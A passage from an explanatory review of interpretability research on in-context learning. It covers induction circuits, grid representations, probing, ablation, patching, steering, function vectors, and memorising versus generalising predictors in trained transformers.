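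*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) proposes a reason the model might not use a map. An induction circuit is a pair of attention mechanisms that together copy from earlier in the prompt. If "bird" followed "apple" before, the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours, so copying gives a valid answer without a map.

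One half of the circuit, the previous-token heads, adds information about the preceding word to each word's hidden state. Over a long walk, each word's average therefore becomes a mixture of the word itself and its neighbours. This is enough to create a map, as the three-word row shows. Let a, c and b be unrelated hidden states for apple, car and bird, all of length 1 and at right angles. Every pair is equally far apart, so the normalised energy is 2/3. Now add to each word the average of its neighbours:

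$$a'=a+c \qquad c'=c+\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b) \qquad b'=b+c$$

The new state for car lies exactly halfway between the other two, and the normalised energy drops to its minimum of 1/3. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors on the 4-by-4 grid, and a single round of mixing produced a clear grid.

Arditi then switched off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Normally, the model gave valid neighbours about 90 per cent of its probability by the end of the walk. This fell to about 85 per cent without 32 random heads, and to about 40 per cent without the 32 strongest induction heads, which do the copying. The grid was still visible in the hidden states after the induction heads were switched off, so this representation can survive the loss of most of the ability it was supposed to explain.

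The map is probably still useful for predicting the next word, though not essential. Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, erased three directions that carried the grid, and the probability on valid neighbours fell from 89 to 70 per cent. Erasing three random directions had no effect. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring, and also concluded that copying and a representation of the overall structure both contribute.

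### When the model needs the map for something else

Copying would not help with a question whose answer never follows directly from the list. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models could use the map to answer such questions. They call a representation deployable in a given context if it "plays a causal role in responding to that context", and inert if it doesn't, even when a probe can decode it. A representation is flexibly deployable if it also works in contexts other than the one that produced it. The distinction between deployable and inert representations closely matches the one between information a model uses and information that is merely decodable.

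The researchers tested four open models: Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The maps were lines of 16 or 25 words and grids of 4 by 4 or 5 by 5. In general the hidden states came to reflect the map, though for some combinations of model and map the structure formed early and then decayed. For each combination, the researchers chose the prompt length at which distances between hidden states best matched distances on the map, so the models had to answer when their representations were at or near their best.

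In their first experiment, the researchers kept the task of predicting a valid next word but varied when the model had to predict it. In the immediate condition, the walk was at the start of the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the delayed condition, the walk was in the user's message, and the chat template's markers separated it from the answer. Across 1,000 assignments of words to positions, the models predicted reliably in the immediate condition but poorly in the delayed one. The hidden states reflected the map about equally well in both conditions, and slightly better in the delayed one. Lengthening the walks to 1,500 steps didn't help.

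Lepori and colleagues conclude that the models had the map but could not use it a few tokens later. Arditi's account suggests that accuracy may have dropped because the models lost an easy way to copy. In the immediate condition, the last token is a word from the walk, so the model can look up what followed that word before. In the delayed condition, the last token is a marker, and copying what usually follows it does not help. Either way, accuracy differed greatly between conditions with equally good maps, but correct answers in the immediate condition may have depended little on the map.

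### Applying a rule on the grid

The second experiment makes copying much less useful. After the walk, the prompt gives pairs of words that illustrate a rule, such as "move two places down". It then gives a new word, and the model must name the word two places below it. Since the words are arbitrary, the model has to know their positions to apply the rule. Most prompts had ten pairs, but those for the two-step rule on the 4-by-4 grid had six, because only eight such pairs exist.

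All four open models struggled. Their best results on grids were about 40 per cent, on the 4-by-4 grid with the one-step and two-step rules. For the one-step rule, the right baseline is a model that names any neighbour of the word in question, which it can find by copying. On the 4-by-4 grid, 12 words have a word below them. Two of these have two neighbours, six have three and four have four, so a random neighbour is correct with probability

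$$\frac{2\times\frac12+6\times\frac13+4\times\frac14}{12}=\frac13$$

Lepori and colleagues give baselines of 33.3 per cent for this grid, 31.2 per cent for the 5-by-5 grid, and 53.3 and 52.1 per cent for the two lines. An accuracy of 40 per cent is only slightly better than a model would get by naming a neighbour.

They give no such baseline for the two-step rule, where the answer is never a neighbour. But the six example pairs use 12 of the 16 words, and the word the model is asked about is a thirteenth. No two questions have the same answer, so a model that avoids words already in the prompt has three left and a one-in-three chance of being right. The 40 per cent accuracy on this rule is therefore also much less impressive than it would be against a baseline of one in 16.

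A model might fail because it can't work out the rule, regardless of what it knows about the map. To test this, Lepori and colleagues described the grid by listing every word's coordinates. Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models scored above 75 per cent on the 4-by-4 grid. So at least those models could infer and apply the rule when the positions were in the text.

This control doesn't show that the hidden map was accurate enough for the task. Written coordinates are exact, whereas the map in the hidden states is an approximate pattern of distances, recovered by averaging many occurrences of each word. A model might use that pattern and still pick the wrong word because the pattern is imprecise. Lepori and colleagues did not intervene on the map, so they inferred from the wrong answers and the measurements of the hidden states that the model did not use it.

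One of those measurements compared the energy of words in the walk with the energy of the same words in the pairs that illustrate the rule. The structure was weaker in the pairs, which suggests that the model had only partly carried the map over from the walk to the words it needed to reason about. A probe trained on the walk alone would not detect this.

### Models that reason in writing

Lepori and colleagues also tried the rule task on four closed models that write out their reasoning: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. With 1,500-step walks, some did fairly well on the lines, but accuracy collapsed on the grids. (These were leading models in 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.)

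When the prompt described the grid, both Gemini models scored at or near 100 per cent, so applying the rule was not what made the task hard. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often but not always mentioned a grid of the right size. This test was lenient, because an answer could pass even if it put every word in the wrong place. Telling the models the size of the grid, and that the examples mapped one position to another, improved their accuracy on the rule task but did not make it perfect.

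Written reasoning had mixed effects. Cutting Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning to the minimum of 128 tokens often lowered its accuracy, while turning reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes raised accuracy considerably. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash may then have relied on its hidden representations instead of faulty written steps. They had no access to the hidden states, so they couldn't test this, and it is also unknown whether these models formed maps they didn't use or formed none.

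### Demonstrations from other grids

If the model has formed the map but does not use it, a better prompt might lead it to do so. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* by adding complete demonstrations of the task to the prompt. They used the two-step rule on five layouts, including ordinary grids and one whose edges wrap around.

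Their "shot" is larger than usual and consists of a whole walk, the pairs that illustrate the rule, a question and its answer. Each shot assigns words to positions afresh, so the model can't copy positions from one shot to the next. Even their zero-shot prompt contains a walk and several solved pairs, so most other studies would call it few-shot. "Demonstration" below means one complete shot.

Accuracy rose with demonstrations in nine models from seven families, even when every demonstration used a different layout from the final question. GPT-6.1-Terra, a closed OpenAI model, exceeded 80 per cent with 32 demonstrations, although the researchers had turned off its written reasoning.

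They examined the hidden states of the open models, focusing on three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. For each layout, they trained a probe to turn a word's hidden state into a few coordinates, usually two, so that neighbouring words ended up close together. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random pair of neighbours as more likely to be neighbours than a random pair of non-neighbours. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

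The demonstrations improved Qwen3-4B's answers without making the map easier to decode. In layer 20, the probe scored 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16, and the normalised energy of the words in the final walk also stayed flat.

### What moved instead

The researchers trained a new probe for each number of demonstrations, so equal scores don't mean that the map was in the same place. In one check, using the model's last layer, a probe trained without demonstrations scored only 0.66 on hidden states from prompts with 16 demonstrations, while a probe trained on those prompts scored 0.74.

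They also measured the overlap between the directions that the two probes used, on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical). In the last layer, the overlap was 0.19 between no demonstrations and 16, but 0.88 between 16 and 32. The high overlap between 16 and 32 suggests that the low one doesn't just reflect random variation in training the probes. The directions that encode the map changed a lot when demonstrations were first added, but little from 16 to 32.

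Matsutani and colleagues measured the activation shift separately by subtracting each word's hidden state without demonstrations from its hidden state with them, then averaging over all words and prompts. This average shift was nearly at right angles to the directions that encode the map.

By itself this is unremarkable. Hidden states in Qwen3-4B have 2,560 numbers, and the probe for an ordinary grid uses only two directions. A random vector would typically make an angle of about

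$$\arccos\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{2560}}\approx 88.4^\circ$$

with that plane. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that their argument can't rest on the angle alone and point to the probe results as well. Averaging over words also removes any movement of one word relative to another, which is the kind of movement that would alter the map.

The angle does show why the size of an activation shift is such weak evidence of a change in strategy. As with the distances between sciences, a shift common to all the words leaves the map unchanged, whatever its size. The shift might move the hidden states to where later layers can use the map, or it might only reflect the longer prompt. A probe score of about 0.77 doesn't distinguish between these possibilities either, because it occurred with both lower and higher accuracy.

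In the cooling problem, too, a probe might decode the cooling rate equally well with and without examples, even if the model used that rate to calculate its answer in only one of the two cases.

### Whether the map now matters more

Matsutani and colleagues tested whether demonstrations made the models rely on the map by using erasure, which deletes directions from the hidden states. They erased the map's directions from every word of the final walk, at every layer, and measured how far the log probability of the correct answer fell. Because the map could also be read from other directions, they trained a new probe and erased again, for 20 rounds. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions and changed each hidden state by the same amount.

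The table gives the fall in log probability for two of the 15 combinations of model and layout. A fall of 0.1 means the correct answer became about 10 per cent less probable.

| Model and grid | Demonstrations | Erase the map | Erase random directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 4 by 4 | 0 | 0.117 | 0.221 | −0.104 |
| Qwen3-4B, 4 by 4 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.052 | +0.054 |
| Qwen3-14B, 3 by 5 | 0 | −0.022 | 0.069 | −0.092 |
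| Qwen3-14B, 3 by 5 | 16 | 0.083 | 0.018 | +0.065 |

The difference increased with demonstrations in all 15 combinations, and the increase was significant in 12. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that the models used the map more, but still only partially.

But the two models in the table show this result for different reasons. In Qwen3-14B, erasing the map became more harmful. In Qwen3-4B, it became slightly less harmful, and the difference rose only because random erasure became much less harmful. Erasing the map became more harmful in eight of the 15 combinations and less harmful in seven, while random erasure became less harmful in all 15.

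The comparison is still valid. If demonstrations make answers more robust in general, erasing the map should also do less damage, unless the model relies on it more. Erasing the map did more damage than random erasure in nine combinations with 16 demonstrations, but in only one without demonstrations. This is reasonable evidence that the model relies relatively more on the map when given demonstrations, but the effects are small. They might also understate the map's role, because a new probe could still partly read the map after 20 rounds of erasure, scoring 0.68 in layer 20 of Qwen3-4B with 16 demonstrations.

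Two other measurements fit this conclusion. With demonstrations, the map's structure was stronger in the words of the final question's rule pairs, where Lepori and colleagues had found it weak. Attention also moved from those pairs towards the walk when the model was about to answer.

### Getting the answer by elimination

Matsutani and colleagues caution that greater use of the map explains only part of the gain, and say that elimination accounts for a large part. On the 4-by-4 grid, their models, too, could get a one-in-three chance of being right by avoiding words already in the examples, and demonstrations could teach a model to do this. The share of answers that fell among the three remaining words rose with the number of demonstrations.

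To look for a further gain, they counted only the answers that were among the three remaining words. A model that just eliminated the other words would be right a third of the time. With demonstrations, Llama-3.2-3B did modestly better than that, and the closed models did much better.

They also shuffled the final walk, which removes the information about which words are neighbours but still allows elimination. The closed models became clearly less accurate. The three Qwen3 models did nearly as well with the shuffled walk as with the real one, so most of their improvement did not depend on the map. Most of the evidence about hidden states comes from these three models. The closed models' answers depend much more on the map, but nobody outside the companies can examine their hidden states to look for it.

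## Interventions that test whether the model uses a representation

Matsutani and colleagues erased a grid from a model's hidden states. Researchers can also replace activations or add to them, and what they can conclude from a changed answer depends on which intervention they use.

### Ablation, patching and steering

In ablation, researchers delete something. To delete a direction v (scaled to length 1) from a hidden state h, they measure how far h extends along v and subtract that much:

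$$h' = h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers can delete the corresponding direction from its activations and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the answer changes, it depended on something that the deletion destroyed. That may not be the representation the researchers meant to delete, because enough damage of any kind will change an answer, so they also delete random directions for comparison. If the answer stays the same, the model may have used a second copy of the information, or components that are normally inactive may have taken over.

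*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates activation patching with two prompts. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component, such as an attention head. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is. This is stronger evidence than a changed answer after ablation, because random damage would rarely produce "Paris". A failed patch shows only that this component could not change the answer by itself, which is also why Dalton's failed carry swaps were inconclusive.

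In steering, researchers add something. They often average the hidden states for two kinds of prompt, take the difference v, and add a multiple of it to the hidden state for a new prompt:

$$h' = h+\alpha v$$

If steering changes the model's behaviour as predicted, the vector can cause that behaviour, but the model may produce it in some other way without steering. If steering fails, the researchers may have picked the wrong layer, token or value of α.

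### Task vectors and function vectors

Researchers have used these methods on few-shot prompts for several years. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) credits Hendel and colleagues (2023) with showing that examples create a task-specific direction in activation space, which they called a task vector. Todd and colleagues (2024) used patching to find the attention heads responsible and called the heads' combined output a function vector. Erasing the output of these heads makes in-context learning collapse. Adding the function vector for antonyms to a prompt that contains only the word "hot" can make the model reply "cold".

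Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, worked out what each example contributes. Working mainly with Gemma-2-2B, they blocked the last token's attention to all the examples but one, and recorded the function vector that this example produced alone. They then tried to reconstruct the vector for the whole prompt as a weighted sum:

$$v \approx w_1v_1+w_2v_2+\dots+w_nv_n$$

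The weights were the same for every prompt in a batch, so they could not be fitted to individual prompts. With 3, 5 or 10 examples, the average cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the real vector was at least 0.925. Adding the reconstruction to zero-shot prompts also had most of the effect of adding the real vector.

Unambiguous examples counted for more than ambiguous ones. If the task is to give the past tense, "cut → cut" is ambiguous because it also fits repeating the word. In one set of prompts, three of the ten examples were unambiguous. These three received 32 per cent of the relevant heads' attention, close to an even share, when the examples could not draw on each other, and 61 per cent when later examples could draw on earlier ones, as they normally do.

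These results suggest that each new example pushes the model a little further towards a task. But Wang and colleagues studied simple mappings between words, and they point out that later layers could still make different tasks compete. A gradual change in the function vector could therefore produce an abrupt change in the answers.

### How examples change addition

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) traced a case in which examples clearly change the procedure. Their prompts contain sums that are all too large by one, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by 3+3. The model answers 7 if it follows the examples and 6 if it follows ordinary arithmetic. A prompt with correct sums is a closely matched control because only the examples' answers differ.

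They found the responsible attention heads in Gemma-2-9B with path patching, which replaces activations only along the route from one component to another. One group of heads seems to detect that an example's answer differs from the one the model predicted. A second group retrieves this information at the final equals sign and passes on a signal to add one.

With 16 examples, the model gave the off-by-one answer 86 per cent of the time. The researchers then replaced the outputs of six heads in the second group with the same heads' outputs from the control prompt, and the model gave the ordinary sum 100 per cent of the time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference.

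To test the opposite direction, they took prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where the natural reply is 3, and added the outputs of these six heads and three weaker ones. Together the outputs favoured 4. Each head contributed only part of the effect; for example, one promoted the next number and another suppressed the original. This result is less clear-cut than the first because the researchers measured changes in token scores, not accuracy.

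The model apparently still added correctly, and the examples introduced an extra step. GPT-5.2's hybrid solution to the consumer-surplus problem was similar in form, deriving the quantity from the law and then interpolating. However, Ye and colleagues' examples contradict the model's prior knowledge, while Jang and colleagues' examples agree with it, so the two cases may involve different heads.

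Ye and colleagues found that the model also used the six heads in base-8 addition, where it seemed to compute the ordinary sum and sometimes adjust it. For instance, 25+16 is 41 in base 10 and 43 in base 8. When the sum needed no adjustment, the model correctly left it unchanged on 93 of 100 problems. When the sum needed adjustment, the model adjusted it correctly on only 14 or 16 of 100, depending on whether one digit or both had to change. When they replaced the heads' outputs, the model never adjusted the sum. The model was therefore using this mechanism (claim 3), even though the mechanism usually gave wrong answers when an adjustment was needed (claim 5).

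### Pushing models between copying and recall

*To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) examines whether a model answers from its prompt or from memory, which is closer to the choice between fitting and applying a law. In one item, the model has to name the continent Elkhorn Ridge is on. The correct answer is Antarctica, but the prompt mentions the Americas, either in a false statement about the ridge or in an irrelevant sentence about seeds.

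They averaged the hidden states at the false answer ("Americas") over thousands of irrelevant contexts and subtracted the average over relevant ones. Adding this vector should make a model treat the context as irrelevant and answer from memory, while subtracting it should make the model copy from the context. The table gives the results for the best layer on one of their two sets of questions.

| Model | Correct answers from memory after adding 30 times the vector | False answers copied after subtracting 3 times the vector |
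|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 66% | 34% |
| T5Gemma-2B | 74% | 46% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 25% | 15% |

(For T5Gemma, the paper's text gives 73 and 54 per cent.) Before steering, the models almost never gave the correct answer when the context stated a false one.

Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall, in the sense that inducing it takes a smaller intervention, works at more positions in the prompt and does less harm to fluency. However, the peak success rates were higher for recall.

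The size of the intervention affects what the result shows. The vector is the average hidden state for irrelevant contexts minus the average for relevant ones, so adding it once moves a typical hidden state from the relevant average to the irrelevant one. Adding it once was too weak to change the models' answers. Adding it 30 times probably takes the hidden state well outside its normal range. The researchers describe the effect as jamming, because the model's attention to the false answer collapses in later layers.

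The vector may therefore prevent the model from reading the word "Americas", leaving it with only its memory. That would still show that memorized information remains available when the context overrides it. It would not show that movement along this vector normally determines whether models use context or memory.

### When reading and steering disagree

Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma-2-9B to answer incorrectly, then asked it to judge factual statements true or false. They split its hidden states into 16,384 features using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents each hidden state with only a few active features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with a truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them.

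Deleting 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13 per cent of the answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27 per cent. Deleting features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and deleting random features flipped 1 per cent. The gap between the features on both lists and the probe-only features was smaller when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half (12.2 against 8.5 per cent).

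The probe had still found something the model used, since deleting the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1 per cent of answers. But the probe's weights were a poor guide to which features mattered, partly because they don't reflect how active each feature is. When the researchers took activity into account, deleting 16 features flipped 17.6 per cent of answers.

Two details limit what the flips show. Most features are inactive on any one statement, so deleting random ones probably changes very little and is a weak baseline. In a breakdown of 90 flips, 86 went from "True" to "False". Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent, so the deletion didn't make the model honest, but it may have removed a leaning towards the word "True".

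Nadaf reports the opposite mismatch, in which steering works but reading fails. Each of his function vectors is an average activation shift, the mean hidden state at the last token with examples in the prompt minus the mean without them. He tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Adding the shift to the hidden states on zero-shot prompts raised average accuracy by 25 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model. This is good evidence that activation shifts can affect answers on simple tasks like these.

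Nadaf used the logit lens to test whether the answer was readable before steering. The lens turns hidden states from earlier layers into token scores by applying the model's final step to them. He counted the lens as successful if the right token was among the top ten in more than 10 per cent of cases at the best layer, and steering as successful if accuracy exceeded 10 per cent.

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
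|---|---|---|
| Logit lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens fails | 10 | 1 |

Stronger decoders recovered the answer in some of the ten cases where only steering had worked. A small neural network recovered it in five. A tuned lens, which learns a simple correction for each layer, recovered it in only one case, out of 14 because that analysis counts the cases differently. Nadaf also trained the network on shuffled labels to check that it wasn't just learning which answers were common. This check ruled out apparent successes at reading an object's colour in all six models.

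The five remaining cases may partly reflect how he scored the answers. Steering succeeded if the right answer appeared anywhere in the first few tokens, usually five, while the lens succeeded only if it decoded the answer as the next token. At the last layer, the lens is the same as the model's own output step, so it should decode any answer that the model is about to give. Yet when the base version of Llama-3.1-8B had to name capitals, steering reached 88 per cent accuracy, while the lens decoded the answer in at most 7.8 per cent of cases at any layer, even after steering. Probably the model wrote something else before the capital, or the lens's output was checked against a different form of the word.

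Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a direction in Gemma 3 4B's activations that distinguished a gambler's settled gains and losses from those still open. It ranked 91 per cent of validation pairs correctly. When they added the direction at various strengths, the median change in the model's bets was zero, and reversing the direction did not reverse the small average change. They tested only one layer and one token position, so the information might still affect bets through other layers or positions.

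### How a successful intervention can mislead

Patching part of a hidden state can change a model's answer through a pathway that the model never normally uses. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. The first depends on the prompt but does not affect later layers. The second would change the answer, but it is zero for every ordinary prompt. The hidden state is (2, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (0, 0) for the Colosseum.

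If we now patch only the direction (1, 1), which mixes the two numbers, the Colosseum's state changes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because (1, 1) is the Eiffel Tower's component along that direction. The second number is no longer zero, and the answer changes. Copying the whole hidden state would give (2, 0) and leave the answer unchanged, but a researcher who saw only the result of the (1, 1) patch might conclude that the model stores the landmark's location along that direction.

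Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing every such patch with a patch of the whole state. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of parts at right angles to each other add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the other parts must have a combined effect in the opposite direction. In the example, patching the other direction, (1, −1), would set the second number to −1 and cancel the first patch.

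This happens often when researchers train a direction to change the answer as much as possible. In one test with film reviews, patching a trained direction in a small Qwen model moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective. They note that other researchers dispute the dormant-pathway explanation, but a patch that has a larger effect than replacing the whole state is suspicious whether or not that explanation is right.

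Steering has a similar problem, because many different vectors can cause the same behaviour. Nadaf cites a study that found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that each caused the same behaviour. So if steering with a vector made a model fit a line, that would be weak evidence that the model uses the same vector when it is given few-shot examples.

### A test for the law and the fitted line

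Jang and colleagues say that establishing a mechanism still requires patching and steering experiments. A test on the simplified cooling problem could work as follows.

1. Choose questions that the model answers according to the law without examples, and on which the law and the line disagree. For an object at 60°C after ten minutes, the law gives 30.0 minutes and the two-example line gives 39.6. Ideally the two answers would also start with different digits, so that they differ from the first token.
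2. Run each question with the cooling examples and with a control prompt that has the same format and number of examples, taken from other physics tasks. Subtract the average hidden state for the control prompts from the average for the few-shot prompts. The difference is the shift to test.
3. On new questions, add the shift to the control prompts and subtract it from the few-shot prompts.
4. Repeat step 3 with random directions of the same length. A harder comparison is the shift between two different control prompts, because random directions often do very little.

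If the shift makes the model fit the line, adding it should move answers towards 39.6, and subtracting it should bring them back to 30.0, the law's answer. Adding or subtracting random directions should do neither. The return to 30.0 would be especially informative because many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering 39.6, but few would make it answer exactly 30.0.

The model's preference for the line can be measured as

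$$D=\log P(\text{line's answer})-\log P(\text{law's answer})$$

In Jang and colleagues' log-probability test, adding examples raised D by 3.1 to 4.2, depending on the model. The share of the change that disappears when the shift is subtracted is

$$\frac{D_{\text{few-shot}}-D_{\text{subtracted}}}{D_{\text{few-shot}}-D_{\text{control}}}$$

A share of 1 means the preference has returned to its level under the control prompt. Following Tanyel and Ayvaz, researchers should also copy the whole hidden state from the control prompt at the same layer. If subtracting the shift has a much larger effect than copying the state, the shift may be working through an unusual mechanism.

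A model needs data to fit a line, and the control prompts contain no cooling examples, so adding the shift to them can move the answer to 39.6 only if the shift encodes the line itself. Every few-shot prompt should therefore use the same two examples. One can then replace the object at 40°C with the one at 50°C, which changes the line's prediction to 35.8, and check that the new shift moves answers to 35.8 instead. If the shift encodes only an instruction to fit a line, neither test will work on the control prompts. The shift would then have to be added to prompts that contain the cooling examples but on which the model still follows the law.

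It would also help to include prompts with one example. When Jang and colleagues varied the number of examples, GPT-5.2's accuracy in economics fell from 88.3 per cent to 76.4 with one example and to 72.7 with ten. About three-quarters of the loss therefore appeared with a single example. The model might have scaled that example's answer up or down, but it could not have fitted a line to one point. If one example also produces most of the activation shift, fitting a line can't explain most of that shift.

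Finally, the model should answer immediately with a number. If it writes out its reasoning, the edit has to apply to every token it writes, because later tokens can still attend to the examples.

The possible outcomes support different claims from the first section's list of five.

| Outcome | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Hidden states differ more between few-shot and control prompts than between two control prompts | Claims 1 and 2: the activations change, and the content of the examples contributes |
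| Adding or subtracting the shift changes answers more than the comparison directions do, but towards neither value | Claim 3: the changed activations affect the answer |
| Without any edits, few-shot answers follow the line as the examples vary | Claim 4: the answers follow the alternative procedure |
| Unedited answers follow the line, adding the shift gives the line's answer and subtracting it restores the law's | Claims 3 and 4, and that the shift helps to cause the switch |
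| Only adding the shift works | The shift can cause fitting, but the examples may cause it in another way |
| Only subtracting the shift works | Claim 3, though the shift isn't enough by itself |
| The comparison directions work equally well | Nothing beyond claims 1 and 2 |

None of these outcomes supports claim 5, that the new procedure gives correct answers, because the test uses questions on which the line is wrong. Claim 5 needs a separate accuracy test on ordinary questions.

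## Models trained so that their strategies are known

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what data GPT-5.2 was trained on, so any list of the procedures it might apply to a cooling problem is partly guesswork. When researchers train a small transformer from scratch on an artificial task, they know all of its training data. They can write each plausible strategy as a formula, calculate its predictions for any prompt, and compare them with the model's.

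### Two ways to predict the next ball

Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on three tasks of this kind. In one, the model predicted the next ball drawn from an urn. Each training sequence came from one urn in a fixed set of 4 to 4,096 urns.

The memorising predictor assumes that the balls come from one of the training urns. It calculates how probable each urn is, given the draws so far, and takes a weighted average of their contents:

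$$M(k)=\sum_{d}P(\text{urn }d\mid\text{draws})\;w_d(k)$$

Here w_d(k) is the share of balls in urn d that are of type k. The generalising predictor allows for any possible urn, so it needs only the counts:

$$G(k)=\frac{n_k+1}{n+m}$$

where n is the number of balls drawn, n_k of them are of type k, and there are m types.

Suppose there are only two training urns, one with 80 per cent red balls and one with 20 per cent, and the rest of the balls in each are blue. The model now sees draws from a new urn that is 60 per cent red.

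| Draws so far | Memorising predictor, chance of red | Generalising predictor, chance of red |
|---|---|---|
| 6 red out of 10 | 76% | 58% |
| 60 red out of 100 | 80% | 60% |

With more draws, the generalising predictor converges on the right answer, while the memorising predictor moves further from it because the draws increasingly favour the 80 per cent urn over the 20 per cent one.

The other two tasks have the same structure. In linear regression, the model receives inputs with noisy outputs and predicts the next output. The memorising predictor averages over the linear functions used in training, while the generalising predictor fits a new line by ridge regression, a variant of least squares. In classification, the model receives labelled items and then a noisy version of one of them without its label. It can compare this noisy item with the items from training or with the labelled items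 in the prompt.

On all three tasks, models trained on few urns, functions or items behaved like the memorising predictor, and models trained on many behaved like the generalising one. At intermediate numbers, a model often generalised first and then moved towards memorising as training continued.

### Measuring which predictor a model is closer to

To put a number on this, Wurgaft and colleagues used relative distance. Let h be the trained model's predictions, and let d measure how far apart two sets of predictions are. Then

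$$r=\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\qquad\qquad d_{\text{rel}}=\frac{r+1}{2}$$

The relative distance is 0 if the model matches the generalising predictor (G) and 1 if it matches the memorising predictor (M). For example, if the model is 0.02 from G and 0.08 from M, and the two predictors are 0.10 apart, then r = (0.02 − 0.08)/0.10 = −0.6 and the relative distance is 0.2, so the model is much closer to the generalising predictor.

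The measure assumes that the model lies on a line between the two predictors. A model that is 0.50 from both resembles neither, but it would score 0.5, the same as a model exactly halfway between them. When the assumption fails, the score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and Wurgaft and colleagues then set it to the nearer end. They say this is relatively rare, and they also report the absolute distances, so readers could see if a model was far from both predictors.

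Anyone using this scale on few-shot prompts would need to run the same check, because a model that answers a cooling question with nonsense could score 0.5 and appear to be halfway through a change of strategy.

### Strategy as a mixture

Many of the models did fall between the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues describe their behaviour as a weighted average:

$$h=w\,M+(1-w)\,G$$

If the weight w on memorising is 0.2, a model that had seen 6 red balls out of 10 would give red a probability of 0.2 × 0.76 + 0.8 × 0.58 ≈ 0.62, which is between the memorising predictor's 0.76 and the other predictor's 0.58. Whether the model has switched strategy then depends on how far w has moved.

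Their account also predicts the weight from the conditions of training:

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}\qquad\qquad \eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K$$

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much better the memorising predictor does on the training tasks. ΔK is a penalty for its greater complexity, which the researchers estimated by compressing each predictor's code and data. The memorising predictor has to store every urn, so the penalty grows with the number of urns. Early in training the penalty dominates and the model generalises, but the first term can overtake it later. The weight changes fastest around η = 0, rising from 0.2 to 0.8 as η goes from −1.4 to 1.4, so a change of degree can still look sudden.

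The formula has three adjustable constants, including one in the complexity penalty. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them on 80 per cent of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and kept the rest for testing. Over 72 sets of such combinations, the average scores were an R² of 0.97 for regression, a rank correlation of 0.97 for urns, and an agreement of 0.92 for classification. This is more impressive than fitting a separate weight to every model, because three constants are much less able to fit arbitrary results.

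A single calculation could produce outputs that lie between those of the two formulas, so a good fit does not show that a network contains two separate components and adds their results. Wurgaft and colleagues did not examine the networks' internals, and they leave open how a network would do the weighting.

The kind of mixture would also matter for scientific problems with a numerical answer. The urn models mix probabilities. A language model that did the same on the cooling problem, with a weight of 0.2 on the straight line, would answer 30 minutes on about 80 per cent of attempts and 39.6 minutes on the others. If it instead took the weighted average of the two numbers, as in the regression task, it would answer 31.9 minutes every time. The average answer is the same in both cases, so researchers would have to look at individual answers to tell which kind of mixture the model used.

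### Four strategies and their attention patterns

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) connects strategies of this sort to what happens inside the network. It uses a task from *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024), in which the model reads a sequence of states generated by a Markov chain. The probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one, and there are ten states, so each chain is a 10-by-10 table of probabilities. Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on between 8 and 1,024 chains.

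A network can memorise the training chains or generalise to new ones, and in either case it can use the frequency of each state or the transitions between states. As a simplified example, suppose there are two states and the sequence so far is ABABABA. A is slightly more common than B, so generalising from frequencies gives a probability of (3 + 1)/(7 + 2) ≈ 0.44 that B comes next. But B has followed A all three times, so generalising from transitions gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.80. The two memorising strategies use frequencies or transitions to identify a training chain, then apply that chain's table.

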